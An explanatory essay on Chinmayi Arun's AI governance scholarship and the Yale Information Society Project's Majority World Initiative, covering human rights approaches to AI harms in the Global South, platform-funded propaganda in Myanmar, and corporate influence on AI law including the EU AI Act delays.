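# AI governance work at Yale's Information Society Project under Chinmayi Arun

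## The Yale centre, its executive director and her 2019 human rights argument

The Information Society Project (ISP) is a research centre at Yale Law School in New Haven, Connecticut. It studies how the internet and newer information technologies, including artificial intelligence, affect law and society. Jack Balkin, a Yale professor of constitutional law, founded the centre in 1997 and directs it. Knight Foundation's profile *Jack M. Balkin* lists two other Yale programmes that he runs, one on freedom of expression and one on law and media.

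Much of the centre's research comes from its fellows, some resident in New Haven and some affiliated from elsewhere. Nikolas Guggenberger, a scholar of platform regulation, described them when he became executive director in 2019, in an interview with The Politic titled *Nikolas Guggenberger, New Executive Director of the Yale Information Society Project*. He said that most were lawyers, but that they also included journalists, political scientists and communication scholars, and that new fellows arrived from abroad each year. Their subjects included First Amendment doctrine, autonomous weapons and social media in poorer countries.

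Chinmayi Arun, a scholar of technology law from India, has been executive director since 2022, when a conference speaker page, *Chinmayi Arun*, gave her that title. She convenes the ISP's Law and Technology Lectures and its "Ideas Lunches" and leads the community of fellows, according to the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's institute for research on the internet. Executive directors can also pursue their own research. Guggenberger, named to the post in 2019, was to oversee a project on the digital public sphere while continuing his research into platforms, privacy and antitrust law, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nikolas Guggenberger named executive director Information Society Project* (2019). Arun also publishes under her own name, and her writing does not represent the centre's position. She wrote her best-known early argument about AI in 2019, before she became executive director.

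Her earlier career explains much of that argument. Arun taught law in India from 2010 and, at National Law University Delhi, founded and directed the Centre for Communication Governance, which researches internet law and policy. She also worked temporarily as a United Nations human rights officer, covering privacy, online speech and AI, according to Data & Society's *Chinmayi Arun*. She sat on the board of the Global Network Initiative, where technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics agree on how firms should respond when governments demand censorship or user data. Global Network Initiative's *Chinmayi Arun* dates her membership to 2018, and Just Security's *Chinmayi Arun* describes the seat as an alternate's. Companies join the Initiative by choice, and in her 2019 chapter Arun argues for something firmer than voluntary participation.

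### Global South and Majority World

In its geographic sense, "Global South" usually means Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, the Middle East and Asia (except Israel, Japan and South Korea), and Oceania (except Australia and New Zealand), according to *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy*, a Stanford policy brief (Radiya-Dixit and Christin, 2025). Many people find the term less offensive than "Third World" or "developing countries", which both rank nations.

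Some scholars have since extended the term "the South" beyond geography to include people anywhere who live with the effects of colonialism, exploitation or exclusion. In this usage, it covers immigrants under surveillance in the United States but not the governing elite in Delhi.

"Majority World" covers the same regions but stresses that most of humanity lives there. Arun now prefers it, and the ISP used it to name the Majority World Initiative, a programme for scholars from these regions that it launched in November 2022. Radiya-Dixit and Christin doubt that the change of name achieves much. They interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners of AI ethics and policy, some of whom liked "Majority World" because it suggests strength. They concluded that the phrase can lump very different countries together, just as the old one did, and that each polite replacement tends to pick up the stereotypes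 of the term before it. They would rather writers name the region, the community and the structure of power they mean. This is a fair criticism of any broad label, but it weakens Arun's chapter less because the chapter rests on particular cases.

### Four cases of harm

Arun (2019) wrote the chapter "AI and the Global South: Designing for Other Worlds" for *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. She first defines "the South", tracing the term from its links with the "Third World", when it stood for countries with a shared colonial past and shared development goals, to the plural "Souths", made up of different marginal and disenfranchised populations. In *AI and the Global South*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Victoria Heath (2020) explains that the plural lets Arun separate the political and business elites of India, Mexico or China from the poor of the same countries. Arun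 thinks those elites often care more about protecting markets than protecting citizens, so a national government cannot simply speak for everyone whom an AI system may hurt.

Arun then gives four examples, each with a different exploiter. One is Myanmar, where Facebook played a part in the genocide of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Arun treats this as harm that travels from North to South, in which a company designs a product in one society and exports it to another, where it proves dangerous. Hate speech against the Rohingya spread on Facebook, which employed very few people who could read Burmese.

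Her Indian example, in which the exploiters are local, is Aadhaar, the national biometric identity database. The software billionaire Nandan Nilekani helped create the system, and enrolment became mandatory. According to Heath's summary, this caused some people to lose access to welfare and allowed the authorities to use the data to track undocumented migrant workers for deportation.

Arun's third case is refugees in Europe. Governments and humanitarian agencies keep them under surveillance and collect their fingerprints and facial images. Arun allows that the agencies may mean well, but the refugees still lose control over what happens to them and may end up more exposed than before. Her wider definition of the South matters most here, because it includes these refugees even though they live in the North.

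Finally, China sells surveillance technology to authoritarian governments, including Ethiopia's and Zimbabwe's, which can use it to control their populations. This resembles the Myanmar case, except that China is itself usually counted as a Southern country. A South African researcher interviewed by Radiya-Dixit and Christin made a similar complaint about Chinese internet cables in Africa: "their Global South and our Global South [are] not the same."

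Arun argues that systems built elsewhere fail in these places partly because of their design. She wants a society's needs, history, culture and economy at the centre of the design process, as they would be for a house. "Elsewhere" can also mean within the same country, since the examples include Aadhaar, an Indian system for Indians. The relevant distance is between the people who commission a system and the people who have to live under it, and it can be as great within Delhi as between California and Myanmar.

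The other part of the explanation concerns what happens after the failure. Arun writes that when companies deploy these technologies in Southern countries, there are "fewer resources and institutions ...". Every large system makes mistakes, which somebody usually notices and forces the operator to correct if regulators, legal aid and newspapers are strong. Where those institutions are weak, the mistakes stand, and the designers may never hear of them. The two parts of the explanation compound each other, so the same error does more harm and lasts longer. Arun adds that Southern governments hire mostly Western companies to run public services and let them extract data with little oversight, which she calls "data colonization".

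Arun chose the four cases to illustrate types of exploitation, so they can't establish how often AI harms people in the South or how that harm compares with the good it does. They also date from 2019 and concern social media, biometrics and surveillance more than the language models that now dominate the subject. The mechanism does seem to carry over, though. South Centre's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Good Governance* (2026) considers systems that look up official documents and explain them to citizens in plain terms. The South Centre thinks these systems could open up policymaking to marginalised people, but with biased data could just as well automate old prejudices inside public services. Arun's chapter focuses on the second possibility and covers the first much less.

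### What human rights law adds to ethics principles

Companies, governments and universities had begun to answer worries of this kind by publishing principles of AI ethics. Anupama Vijayakumar, in a discussion paper for the Indian think tank RIS, notes that the Council of Europe's tracker lists over 450 documents that discuss such principles. She also cites several scholars, including Arun, who have found Southern perspectives nearly absent from them. This criticism has continued. Gates Cambridge's *Global South voices ‘marginalised in AI Ethics’* (2025) reports on a paper by Abdullah Hasan Safir and colleagues, who conclude that the field still treats the world's majority as "others".

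Arun's alternative is to judge AI by international human rights law, which in her words "offers a standard and a threshold" for debates about innovation. A company can rewrite its own ethics principles and decide for itself whether it has kept them, but it can't do this with a treaty. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and its companion on economic, social and cultural rights, both adopted in 1966, define who holds each right and require the states that join to secure it. The first also requires those states to give victims an effective remedy. The threshold is important because, although many rights allow limits, a government has to justify them, and it can't do so just by pointing to the average benefit of a new technology.

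Aadhaar, which ties a twelve-digit number to a person's fingerprints and iris scans, shows the difference. Suppose a widow in a village goes to collect subsidised grain. Years of manual work have worn down her fingerprint, so the shop's reader can't match it to the stored record, and she goes home without the grain. If the state had adopted an ethics code that listed "inclusion", she could do little more than complain that the state had fallen short of its ideals.

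She has a claim under human rights law. The right most directly at stake is the right to social security, in Article 9 of the economic and social covenant, which India joined in 1979. Arun listed social security, privacy and equality among the chapter's keywords. The duty falls on the Indian state because it made the fingerprint a condition of the benefit, and the fact that a private supplier provided the scanner would not excuse it. A proper remedy would restore her grain, make up for what she missed and give her another way to prove who she is. The migrant worker whom officials trace through the database has a different claim, to privacy, which the civil and political covenant protects for everyone on a state's territory, citizen or not.

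A claimant would have to take her case to Indian officials and courts, because India has not accepted the procedures that let individuals complain to the UN committees overseeing the two covenants. In 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare payments but struck down a provision that had let private companies demand it. A claimant can still challenge her own exclusion, but she has little hope of ending the fingerprint requirement altogether.

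### Companies and weak enforcement

The main objection to the human rights approach is that human rights treaties bind only the states that join them, and companies cannot join. Enforcement is weak even against states, because governments may ignore the findings of UN committees and domestic courts vary enormously. Aadhaar is a comparatively easy case because the state that runs it has working courts. Myanmar is much harder. The state that should have protected the Rohingya was attacking them and had not joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the platform belonged to an American company.

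Arun would not dispute most of this. She writes that the risks of AI are worse for people "without access to human rights law or institutional remedies". She also thinks the existing law is incomplete. Most of it predates the technologies in question, and Heath reports her view that international agreements should spell out digital rights too. One proposal in the chapter would require governments and companies to assess the effects on human rights, and to consult the public, while they design and deploy a new AI system or take an existing one into a new market.

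That last condition fits Facebook in Myanmar. The company commissioned a human rights assessment of its role there and published it in November 2018, more than a year after the army had driven some 700,000 Rohingya out of the country. An assessment when Facebook entered the market would at least have covered who would read the posts in Burmese.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, address companies more fully. They keep the state's duty to protect people from abuses by others, including businesses, and add a responsibility for companies to respect human rights whether or not the local government meets its own obligations. A company should look for harm that its business may do, consult the people affected, act on what it finds and report on it. If it has caused or contributed to harm, it should help repair it. By this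 standard, Facebook could not use the conduct of Myanmar's army as an excuse. The supplier of a faulty fingerprint reader would also bear some responsibility, alongside the Indian state.

The Principles deal well with the objection that human rights don't apply to companies, but they do much less about enforcement. By their own terms, they create no new obligations in international law, and no court exists to apply them. They become enforceable only through legislation, such as the 2017 French law that requires the country's largest companies to publish and carry out plans for preventing abuses, and lets people go to court when they don't. Arun's proposal for mandatory assessments needs the same kind of legislation, and this is the weakest point in her case. By her own account, the countries where people most need the assessments often have the least capacity to demand them, and their elites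 may not want to.

Legislation in the companies' home countries might fill some of the gap, but then the rules for Myanmar or Ethiopia would depend on politics in Washington, Paris or Beijing. IT for Change's *AI Governance from the South* (2026), an issue brief that lists a researcher from Arun's old Delhi centre as a contributor, describes much the same imbalance seven years after the chapter: advanced economies increasingly make the decisions about AI, and the consequences often fall hardest on communities in the Global South. Arun's later work shifts from the people harmed to the companies and their influence on the law, which she calls the Silicon Valley Effect. In an essay quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *Transnational AI and Corporate Imperialism* (2024), she suggested that advocates and regulators may need "coordinated global action, not just local action".

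## The Majority World Initiative, 2022 to 2024

In November 2022 the ISP launched the Majority World Initiative (MWI) to give scholars from outside the United States and Europe more influence over the ideas that companies and regulators use when they decide what people may post online. Those ideas come largely from American and European universities, but most of the people who live with the decisions are elsewhere.

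The programme initially focused on social media rather than AI. According to Media Rights Agenda's *Information Society Project Launches Social Media Scholarship to Support Global South*, it aimed to support scholars of social media governance, meaning the laws, company rules and everyday enforcement that determine what stays online. The ISP would find these scholars, ask what resources they needed to work on the questions they considered important, and promote the results. Vera Franz of the Open Society Foundations, which support the ISP, said the Majority World's perspective was "too often absent" from debates about social media.

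Arun argued for the programme on grounds of research quality as well as fairness. She said that understanding the "global networked public sphere", roughly the public debate that runs through online platforms, required detailed knowledge of particular places, and that Majority World scholars therefore had to work with "minority world" scholars "on an equal footing".

### The fellow and the first cohort

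The ISP planned to hire one MWI Fellow to run the programme. According to its call for applications, the fellow would choose themes in consultation with the executive director, build relationships with Majority World scholars, and commission papers and blog posts from them or publish interviews with them. The fellow would also write white papers or academic articles, organise workshops and a conference, and help Arun and the law school's staff where necessary.

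The post paid $50,000 to $80,000 a year, plus a travel budget and Yale benefits. The ISP wanted someone to start by 1 March 2023. Applicants needed a law degree, a doctorate or an equivalent, and at least one sample of scholarly writing, "preferably in English". They also had to be willing to live in or near New Haven. The ISP encouraged people from the Majority World to apply but did not limit the post to them.

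Arun circulated the call herself. Victor Kapiyo, a lawyer in Nairobi, passed it on to a Kenyan technology policy mailing list in January 2023 in a message titled *Majority World Initiative Fellow*.

The first cohort had eight scholars, including lawyers, academics and policymakers. They discussed what resources would let researchers in their regions concentrate on the most important issues. By August 2024 they had published a series of essays on propaganda and social media governance, each drawing on the part of the Majority World its author knew best. One of the eight was Dang Nguyen, a Vietnamese researcher of digital media then at RMIT University in Melbourne (Campbell, 2024, *Dang Nguyen inaugural scholar of Yale Law School's Majority World Initiative*).

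### Nguyen on automated propaganda

In "Automated Propaganda as Platform Imperative? The Case of Instant Articles", Nguyen treats propaganda as persistent through history but dependent on the media of the time. Researchers of automated propaganda tend to examine isolated instances, such as a single network of fake accounts. Nguyen wants them to study what shapes automated communication in general, namely the "broader political economy, technological development, and regulatory environment" in which media businesses operate.

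Instant Articles, which Facebook launched in 2015, is a good test case because it was an ordinary commercial product. Publishers supplied articles in Facebook's format, and the articles opened quickly inside the Facebook app instead of on the publishers' own sites. Facebook could place advertisements in them and keep 30% of the revenue. The journalist Karen Hao investigated the results in *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation*, published in MIT Technology Review. Large mainstream publishers soon lost interest because they could earn more elsewhere, but Instant Articles paid well for publishers in the Global South, whom Facebook began to admit in 2016. Facebook did little at first to check who was joining, and its design rewarded people who posted identical material on many pages.

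This arrangement paid for propaganda whether or not anyone at Facebook wanted it. Page owners earned more when more people opened an article, and a frightening rumour could draw more readers than careful reporting while costing almost nothing to produce. The same system supplied the advertising for both. Facebook had a similar incentive. Fortune's *How Instant Articles Turned Into Another Facebook Bait-and-Switch* (2017), a commentary published two years after the launch, described the company's overriding aim as getting content that would keep people on its service longer. These incentives give the "platform imperative" in Nguyen's title a concrete meaning, which is that the propaganda follows from how the platform makes money.

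Events in Myanmar fit the argument. In 2015, legitimate news organisations ran six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook there. A year after the 2016 expansion of Instant Articles they ran two, and by 2018 none, according to MIT Technology Review. Clickbait and fake news sites had replaced them, and some owners of these sites made thousands of dollars a month, about ten times the average salary. Victoire Rio, who studied social media in Myanmar, told Amnesty International that many such sites spread stories against the Rohingya in the months before the atrocities of 2017, including claims that Muslims were hiding weapons in mosques.

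The rankings show that the change came after Instant Articles arrived, but not how much of it the product caused, since Facebook use in Myanmar was growing fast in those years and the army ran its own propaganda. Still, the payments, unlike the army's campaign, explain why people with no obvious political purpose would make this material.

If Nguyen is right, deleting fake accounts addresses only part of the problem, because the owner of a deleted page can open another as long as there is advertising money to earn. A regulator would do better to ask whom the platform pays and what it checks before paying them. Meta, Facebook's parent company, ended Instant Articles in 2023, but other platforms also share advertising revenue with the people who post on them.

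The argument works less well for governments, which will pay for propaganda whether or not it makes a profit. One of Nguyen's own examples shows this. It comes from Carnegie Endowment (2024), which interviewed 54 experts on information and media, including Nguyen, with long experience in 29 countries. Nguyen said that foreign researchers studying Vietnam's campaign against COVID-19 noticed the posters and billboards but mostly missed the public loudspeakers in the northern provinces, which mattered far more. The loudspeakers support Nguyen's point that propaganda depends on its medium, but they had no advertisers, so their influence did not depend on a platform's revenue.

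### The panel in North Carolina

While the ISP was setting up the programme, Arun explained some of the thinking behind it on a panel at the University of North Carolina's Center for Information, Technology, and Public Life (CITAP). Nanditha Narayanamoorthy, a postdoctoral researcher at the centre, moderated the panel, which also included Sareeta Amrute of the University of Washington. It apparently took place in February 2023, since the centre's newsletter, *AI governance for the majority world*, dates it to "last Friday" and lists a talk on 2 March as still to come.

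Arun said there that she had stopped using the term "Global South", which she had used in the title of her 2019 chapter. She thought it repeated the inequities of world maps that show colonising countries as larger and more important than they are. The Mercator projection, for example, enlarges Europe relative to Africa. Amrute liked "Majority World" because it draws attention to the many people whom powerful institutions affect and silence. Unlike "Global South", the new name also bears on legitimacy, because if most of humanity lives in these countries, then rules written without them come from a minority. Radiya-Dixit and Christin's objection to broad labels still applies to it.

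The panellists also objected to the usual idea of a "digital divide" between people who have access to technology and people who don't. The newsletter summarised their view as "Access isn't the problem; agency is the problem," where agency means a say in how technology works. Narayanamoorthy proposed asking who controls the design and the data, and who gets to produce knowledge. The group discussed the outsourced workers in Kenya who removed hate speech and violence from ChatGPT's training data. These workers had access to advanced technology and helped to make it, but they had little influence over what it became.

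As a slogan, the panel's claim goes too far, because access is still a problem for some people. Data plans in Chile are expensive enough that people share news as pictures instead of links, a researcher told Carnegie Endowment, and in some indigenous communities in Brazil one person travels to the city, downloads voice messages and brings them home for everyone to hear. The stronger version of the claim is that access alone would not give these people any control over the services they reached.

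Arun also said that lawyers usually approach technology from a viewpoint that puts free speech and innovation first, whereas a Majority World view might put preventing violence and protecting minorities first. After Myanmar it is easy to see why. But a government that gains the power to remove dangerous speech can use it against its critics, and many people in the Majority World fear that. Experts from Indonesia, Morocco, Türkiye and Venezuela told Carnegie's interviewer that their governments had used laws against disinformation to suppress speech. When UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, recommended more government regulation of platforms in 2023, over forty organisations in Asia and the Pacific campaigned against the draft. Free speech is a first priority for plenty of people there too, so Arun's "might" is important. Her view is easiest to defend where private mobs commit the violence and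 the courts are independent, and hardest where the government itself threatens the minority.

Companies in such countries often say that they have no choice but to comply with government demands. Arun challenged them to take the "exit option" more seriously by being willing to leave. Google set a precedent in 2010 when it stopped censoring its Chinese search results and moved the service to Hong Kong. A company that might really leave also has bargaining power, which would strengthen the promises that firms make in bodies such as the Global Network Initiative.

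Leaving also harms users, however, as Amrute described on the same panel. The minority rights groups she studies know that governments watch them on social media, but they still use it to monitor hate speech, record which posts the platform removes after complaints, and broadcast their own events. If the company left, they would lose all this along with the surveillance. The case for exit is therefore strong when staying means handing over the names of dissidents and much weaker when it means blocking a few pages.

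Arun and Amrute both saw a use for AI in content moderation. Arun suggested that it could flag posts that were going viral, so that human moderators could check those first for speech likely to set off violence. This is easier for software than identifying hate speech in Burmese or Amharic, because a program can count shares in any language. Amrute wanted tools that would give moderators more control over their work instead of simply making them faster.

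Finally, Arun recommended that AI risk assessments, and AI governance generally, take account of which groups hold power and which cannot get it. A conventional assessment multiplies how likely a failure is by how bad it would be. A researcher told Carnegie's interviewer that an American bot-detection program wrongly flagged many real Brazilians, because they use hashtags and punctuation in ways that suggest a bot in the United States. An assessor who looked only at the overall error rate might pass the program. An assessor who followed Arun's recommendation would ask which people it was flagging and whether they could get their accounts back. A senator could probably telephone the company, while a street vendor who sells through the same platform might lose the business. The newsletter does not record how Arun would measure power or how much weight she would give it, both of which an assessor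 would need to know.

### What a small programme can change

Yale has an advantage in this work because the largest Western platforms are American companies, whose lawyers trained in American law schools and whose approach to speech owes a great deal to the First Amendment. A scholar from Dhaka or Addis Ababa who wants to change that approach has good reason to seek an audience at Yale. For Nguyen, the benefit was meeting and learning from other scholars in the field, and the aim was to make Majority World perspectives "central" to the global discussion instead of merely "included".

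The difficulty for the Majority World Initiative (MWI) is who gets heard. In April 2024 the ISP held an international conference on propaganda and emerging technologies, with generative AI as a main subject. Arun did not present it as an MWI event in her announcement, *April 5-6 Propaganda and Emerging Technologies conference*, but the programme is a fair sample of whom the centre could bring together. Of the 24 papers with titles, nine named a Majority World country or region, a good share for an American law school. They included papers on AI-generated fake news in Pakistan, political messages on WhatsApp in India and content moderation in Ethiopia. But only two of the nine speakers worked in the places they discussed, Carlos Affonso Souza in Rio de Janeiro and Sinta Dewi Rosadi in Indonesia. The other seven held posts at American or Australian universities.

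Those seven may know the countries intimately, as Nguyen, writing from Melbourne, knows Vietnam. But they had already overcome the barriers of visas, English-language publishing and academic hiring that keep many of their colleagues out. Nguyen had a doctorate from Melbourne and a master's degree from Oxford, and had held another fellowship at Yale, according to RMIT University's *Dang Nguyen*. A programme that recruits through such networks will find excellent people, but it will tend to help those who are already partly established in academia.

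Some of the criticism in Carnegie's article applies to any programme like the MWI, though the article did not discuss the MWI itself. Five of the experts independently rejected the assumption that the Global North is best placed to solve problems of online information, and many wanted more collaboration between Majority World countries in similar circumstances. One example is a 2023 meeting at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro. Zuckerman (2023) recounts in *Disinfo and Elections in the Global Majority* that it grew out of a conversation between Filipino and Brazilian scholars about why their countries' 2022 elections had turned out so differently. Scholars at the University of Massachusetts Amherst helped to organise the meeting, but the question came from the two countries' own experience.

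Sharing control over the agenda is harder than giving scholars a platform. The ISP promised to let Majority World scholars work on what they considered salient, but under the terms of the call, the fellow would settle the themes with the executive director at Yale. Arun's background in Delhi makes this less worrying, but it would be a greater concern under a director who knew less about the regions involved.

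The ISP called the initiative an experiment and hoped that other institutions would draw on it or work with its cohort. Some now run programmes with related aims. Mozilla Foundation's *Tech + Society Fellowship*, for example, places fellows with host organisations in Global Majority countries to combine the host's knowledge of the community with the fellow's technical skill. There is no sign that Mozilla took the idea from Yale. Its programme differs from the MWI on the MWI's weakest point, because the work happens in the countries concerned. A university that wanted to copy the MWI could keep Yale's access to American legal debate while paying fellows to work in their own countries.

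## How AI companies shape law across borders: Arun's argument, 2023 to 2025

Arun's 2019 proposal for mandatory human rights assessments depended on governments willing to legislate. In her next major article, she argued that AI companies help determine what governments are willing to do. She drafted it in 2023 and 2024, according to the Berkman Klein Center, and the *Stanford Journal of International Law* published it in 2025.

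In *The Silicon Valley Effect*, Arun (2025) uses the title phrase for Big Tech's influence on AI's legal order, which she thinks scholars underestimate. "Legal order" here covers more than legislation. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) takes the idea of a transnational legal order from Terence Halliday and Gregory Shaffer, who include both formal rules and the organisations and people that shape how different countries understand and practise law. A company can therefore influence the legal order by lobbying for a treaty clause or by steering regulators' attention away from the harm its products already do.

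Arun begins from the fact that AI companies depend on supply chains and markets in many countries. Competition drives them to exploit and experiment on people where regulation is loose. The companies then use their influence over domestic law and treaties to keep it loose. As they grow more powerful, they can overwhelm even governments that could at first resist them. She concludes that states should stop relying on domestic regulation alone and develop harmonised rules in the public interest.

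### Cheap labour and permissive markets

The examples in Arun's essay *Transnational AI and Corporate Imperialism*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in October 2024, include the Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text for ChatGPT. They earned less than $2 an hour through the outsourcing company Sama, had little time for each decision, and said that the counselling on offer was inadequate. Arun argues that if one country passed a law to protect such workers, the companies could hire in another.

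Low wages might explain much of this, since they would give companies reason to hire in Nairobi even under strict labour laws. But they don't explain the other conditions, because a labour regulator could require more time and better counselling, and both would cost an AI company relatively little.

Arun's example of experimentation is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney. Microsoft reportedly piloted the chatbot in India and appears to have ignored users' complaints there about disturbing conversations until the journalist Kevin Roose described such a conversation in The New York Times. Arun concludes that AI companies are more responsive to people with power. That is plausible, although Microsoft might also have ignored complaints from ordinary users in the United States.

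In a more troubling case, the Ministry of Early Childhood in the Argentine province of Salta worked with Microsoft to predict which girls and young women were likely to become pregnant as teenagers. It is unclear why the project looked only at women, how it linked their data to pregnancy, or what officials meant to do with the predictions. But the ministry was a willing partner, so this is more an example of a government and a company acting together than of a company imposing itself.

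Arun compares harmful AI products to pesticides that the United States bans but still lets its companies export. Americans can end up eating the residue on imported food, and she thinks harmful AI could return in similar ways. For instance, Nelson Mandela was once on an American terrorism list, and a system trained on old records might keep flagging him and the people connected with him long after his status changed.

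### Lobbying in Delhi and clauses in treaties

The Carnegie essay opens with Arun's memory of Facebook in India. The company's head of public policy there was a former law firm partner on friendly terms with judges and ministers. When Arun first had coffee with her, she had one assistant and a place in a shared workspace. A couple of years later she had a suite in a luxury hotel and a growing team of lawyers and policy specialists. Within five years the team filled its own office in central Delhi.

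Facebook evidently thought influence in Delhi was worth paying for, but the story doesn't show how much influence it gained. The company ran an enormous public campaign to save Free Basics, its scheme for free access to a limited set of websites, but in 2016 India's telecoms regulator adopted pricing rules that ended it.

The industry had a clearer success in California. *'Data Colonialism' and the Political Economy of Big Tech* (Arun, 2025), a book review in the legal publication Lawfare, cites Proposition 22, which lets companies such as Uber and Lyft avoid employee protections by treating their drivers as independent contractors. The companies spent about $200 million on the 2020 campaign. However, this was a single American state, and its voters approved the measure.

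To support her claim about international law, Arun says in the same review that the companies lobby the World Trade Organization. *Digital Megaregulation Uncontested?* supports the claim in more detail with a study of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries. The United States championed the agreement's digital rules, which reflected what the paper calls the "Silicon Valley Consensus" of free data flows and permissive privacy regulation. The United States withdrew in 2017, but the other eleven countries kept most of these rules in their own version. The paper attributes this partly to a lack of alternatives and partly to misunderstandings of the digital economy. Arun's broad idea of a legal order is meant to cover this kind of influence, because the rules outlasted the American pressure that produced them.

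### Bradford's three empires

Arun mainly compares her argument with that of Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School. In *Digital Empires* (2023), Bradford describes three powers that compete to regulate technology. The United States relies mainly on markets, China on state control and the European Union on rights.

European rules also spread through what Bradford calls the Brussels Effect. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* gives the example of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The GDPR applied to companies anywhere that handled the data of people in the EU, and many multinationals found it easier to adopt similar standards everywhere than to run different systems in different countries. Reichman and Purnhagen (2025) explain two of the conditions in Bradford's theory: European consumers are unlikely to move away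 to escape the rules, and building a digital product only for the EU makes little sense.

Arun calls Silicon Valley a "fourth digital empire" in a post on Bluesky. She thinks that focusing only on states hides how much the industry influences their policies. Her account is compatible with Bradford's, in which companies spread European rules because it is convenient to follow the same rules everywhere. Arun describes companies trying to change the rules, and the same company could do both, for example by applying the GDPR worldwide while lobbying the EU against its next law.

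Bradford also includes business in her discussion, according to a review, *Anu Bradford, Digital Empires*. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, she writes that technology companies have taken "an outsized role in governing the digital society". But she places them within the American model, while Arun treats their power as an empire of its own.

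Recent events make it harder to separate the companies from their government. Chen (2025), in *The ‘Washington Effect’ could decide the AI race*, describes an American administration "increasingly dominated by Big Tech" that tries to subordinate foreign regulators as well as domestic ones. Indonesia's trade deal is an example. According to Tech Policy Press' *How the United States Used Tariff Deals to Weaken Tech Regulation*, Indonesia agreed in July 2025 to make it easier to send personal data to the United States, in effect against its own data protection law. In return, the United States cut a threatened tariff from 32% to 19%. Arun's account helps to explain why the deal included data rules, since technology companies benefit from them. But no company can impose a tariff, so a state-centred account better explains why Indonesia agreed.

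*The Beijing Effect* identifies Chinese companies as the main drivers of China's influence on data governance abroad, because they supply telecoms and online shopping services around the world. Yet the Chinese party-state keeps varying degrees of control over them. Both Chinese and American companies can spread a legal order, but American companies have more freedom to oppose their own government.

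### What Arun accepts and disputes in "data colonialism"

Arun's review for Lawfare covered *Data Grab* (2024), by the communication scholars Ulises Mejias and Nick Couldry. They argue that technology companies' appropriation of human life as data is a new stage of colonialism. They mean this as more than a metaphor, but they don't claim that it is the same as historical colonialism.

Arun agrees with much of this, including that the explanation needs both colonialism and capitalism, and that old inequalities affect who does the worst work in the data economy and who owns the companies. She thinks the new colonialism builds on the old, a stronger link than Mejias and Couldry draw when they describe the two as running "side by side."

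Arun is less happy with the comparison between taking data and taking land or oil. Oil is in the ground before anyone drills for it, whereas someone has to decide what a dataset records and which categories it uses. She compares the harm from categories that misrepresent people to rebuilding a seafaring community's town without piers. The Carnegie essay gives a plainer example, in which a dataset designed around married couples and their children misdescribes societies where women's ties to their birth families matter more. Paying people for their data would not fix such categories.

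Arun's other objection is that Mejias and Couldry treat law mostly as a remedy, through data protection and workers' lawsuits. She argues that law also enabled colonial land grabs and slavery, and that contract and trade secrets law now lets companies keep exclusive control of the data they collect. She likes Mejias and Couldry's ideas for local resistance but thinks local movements will struggle unless they join forces across borders, because companies can sell a facial recognition product elsewhere if one community rejects it.

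### The European test

Arun's boldest claim is that strong states are only "one election away from vulnerability". The United States is a good example. SOMO's *The United States*, part of the Dutch research group's series on Big Tech lobbying, credits the Biden administration with robust antitrust efforts and concludes that the Trump administration has undone the limited progress. Expertise is also moving towards the companies, and regulators have to recruit from the same people. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), which compares the technology giants' power to that of the East India Company, reports that about 70% of new AI PhDs go into industry, up from about 20% two decades ago.

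On 10 November 2025 Arun wrote on Bluesky that she didn't enjoy being right, but she had predicted that the Silicon Valley Effect "would eventually overpower even strong jurisdictions". She very probably meant the European Union, though she named no jurisdiction, because the Financial Times had reported three days earlier that the European Commission was considering pausing parts of its AI Act, under pressure from technology companies and the American government.

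The Commission published its proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November, and the final version entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The final version postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. The main dates appear in the European Commission's *AI Act* and in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

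| Rules | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI for sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |

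The delay hurts people whom hiring software wrongly rejects, because the Act's high-risk protections will arrive sixteen months later. But the EU did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which apply to the companies Arun has most in mind. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the EU also expanded the enforcement powers of the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations against treating the changes as a broad pause.

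In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU regulates high-risk systems too heavily, but is still disappointed by the amendments to the Act, calling them "more cosmetic than real" and saying that the EU had only gained time. If the industry had overpowered the EU, the amendments should have loosened the rules more.

It is also uncertain how much of the delay companies caused. In 2023 the EU had asked its standards bodies for technical standards to help companies show they complied with the high-risk rules. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one of the standards had appeared. Companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what the rules required. Some of the pressure also came from European companies rather than American ones. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of them, including Airbus and the French AI developer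 Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

ECDPM, a European think tank on development policy, says the wider package can be read as a surrender to Big Tech and Washington or as much-needed simplification. Both readings may be partly right. Galloway and Echikson note in *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam?* that American officials have threatened retaliation against European regulators who crack down on American companies. Such threats make a delay more attractive, even when there is also a good administrative reason for it.

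The AI Liability Directive is better evidence for Arun's argument. The proposal would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their claims in court. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. The companies avoided a duty altogether, whatever part their lobbying played. The European evidence as a whole supports the claim that pressure can delay or prevent new duties, which is a weaker claim than "overpower" implies.

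### Kenya, India and the choices of Southern governments

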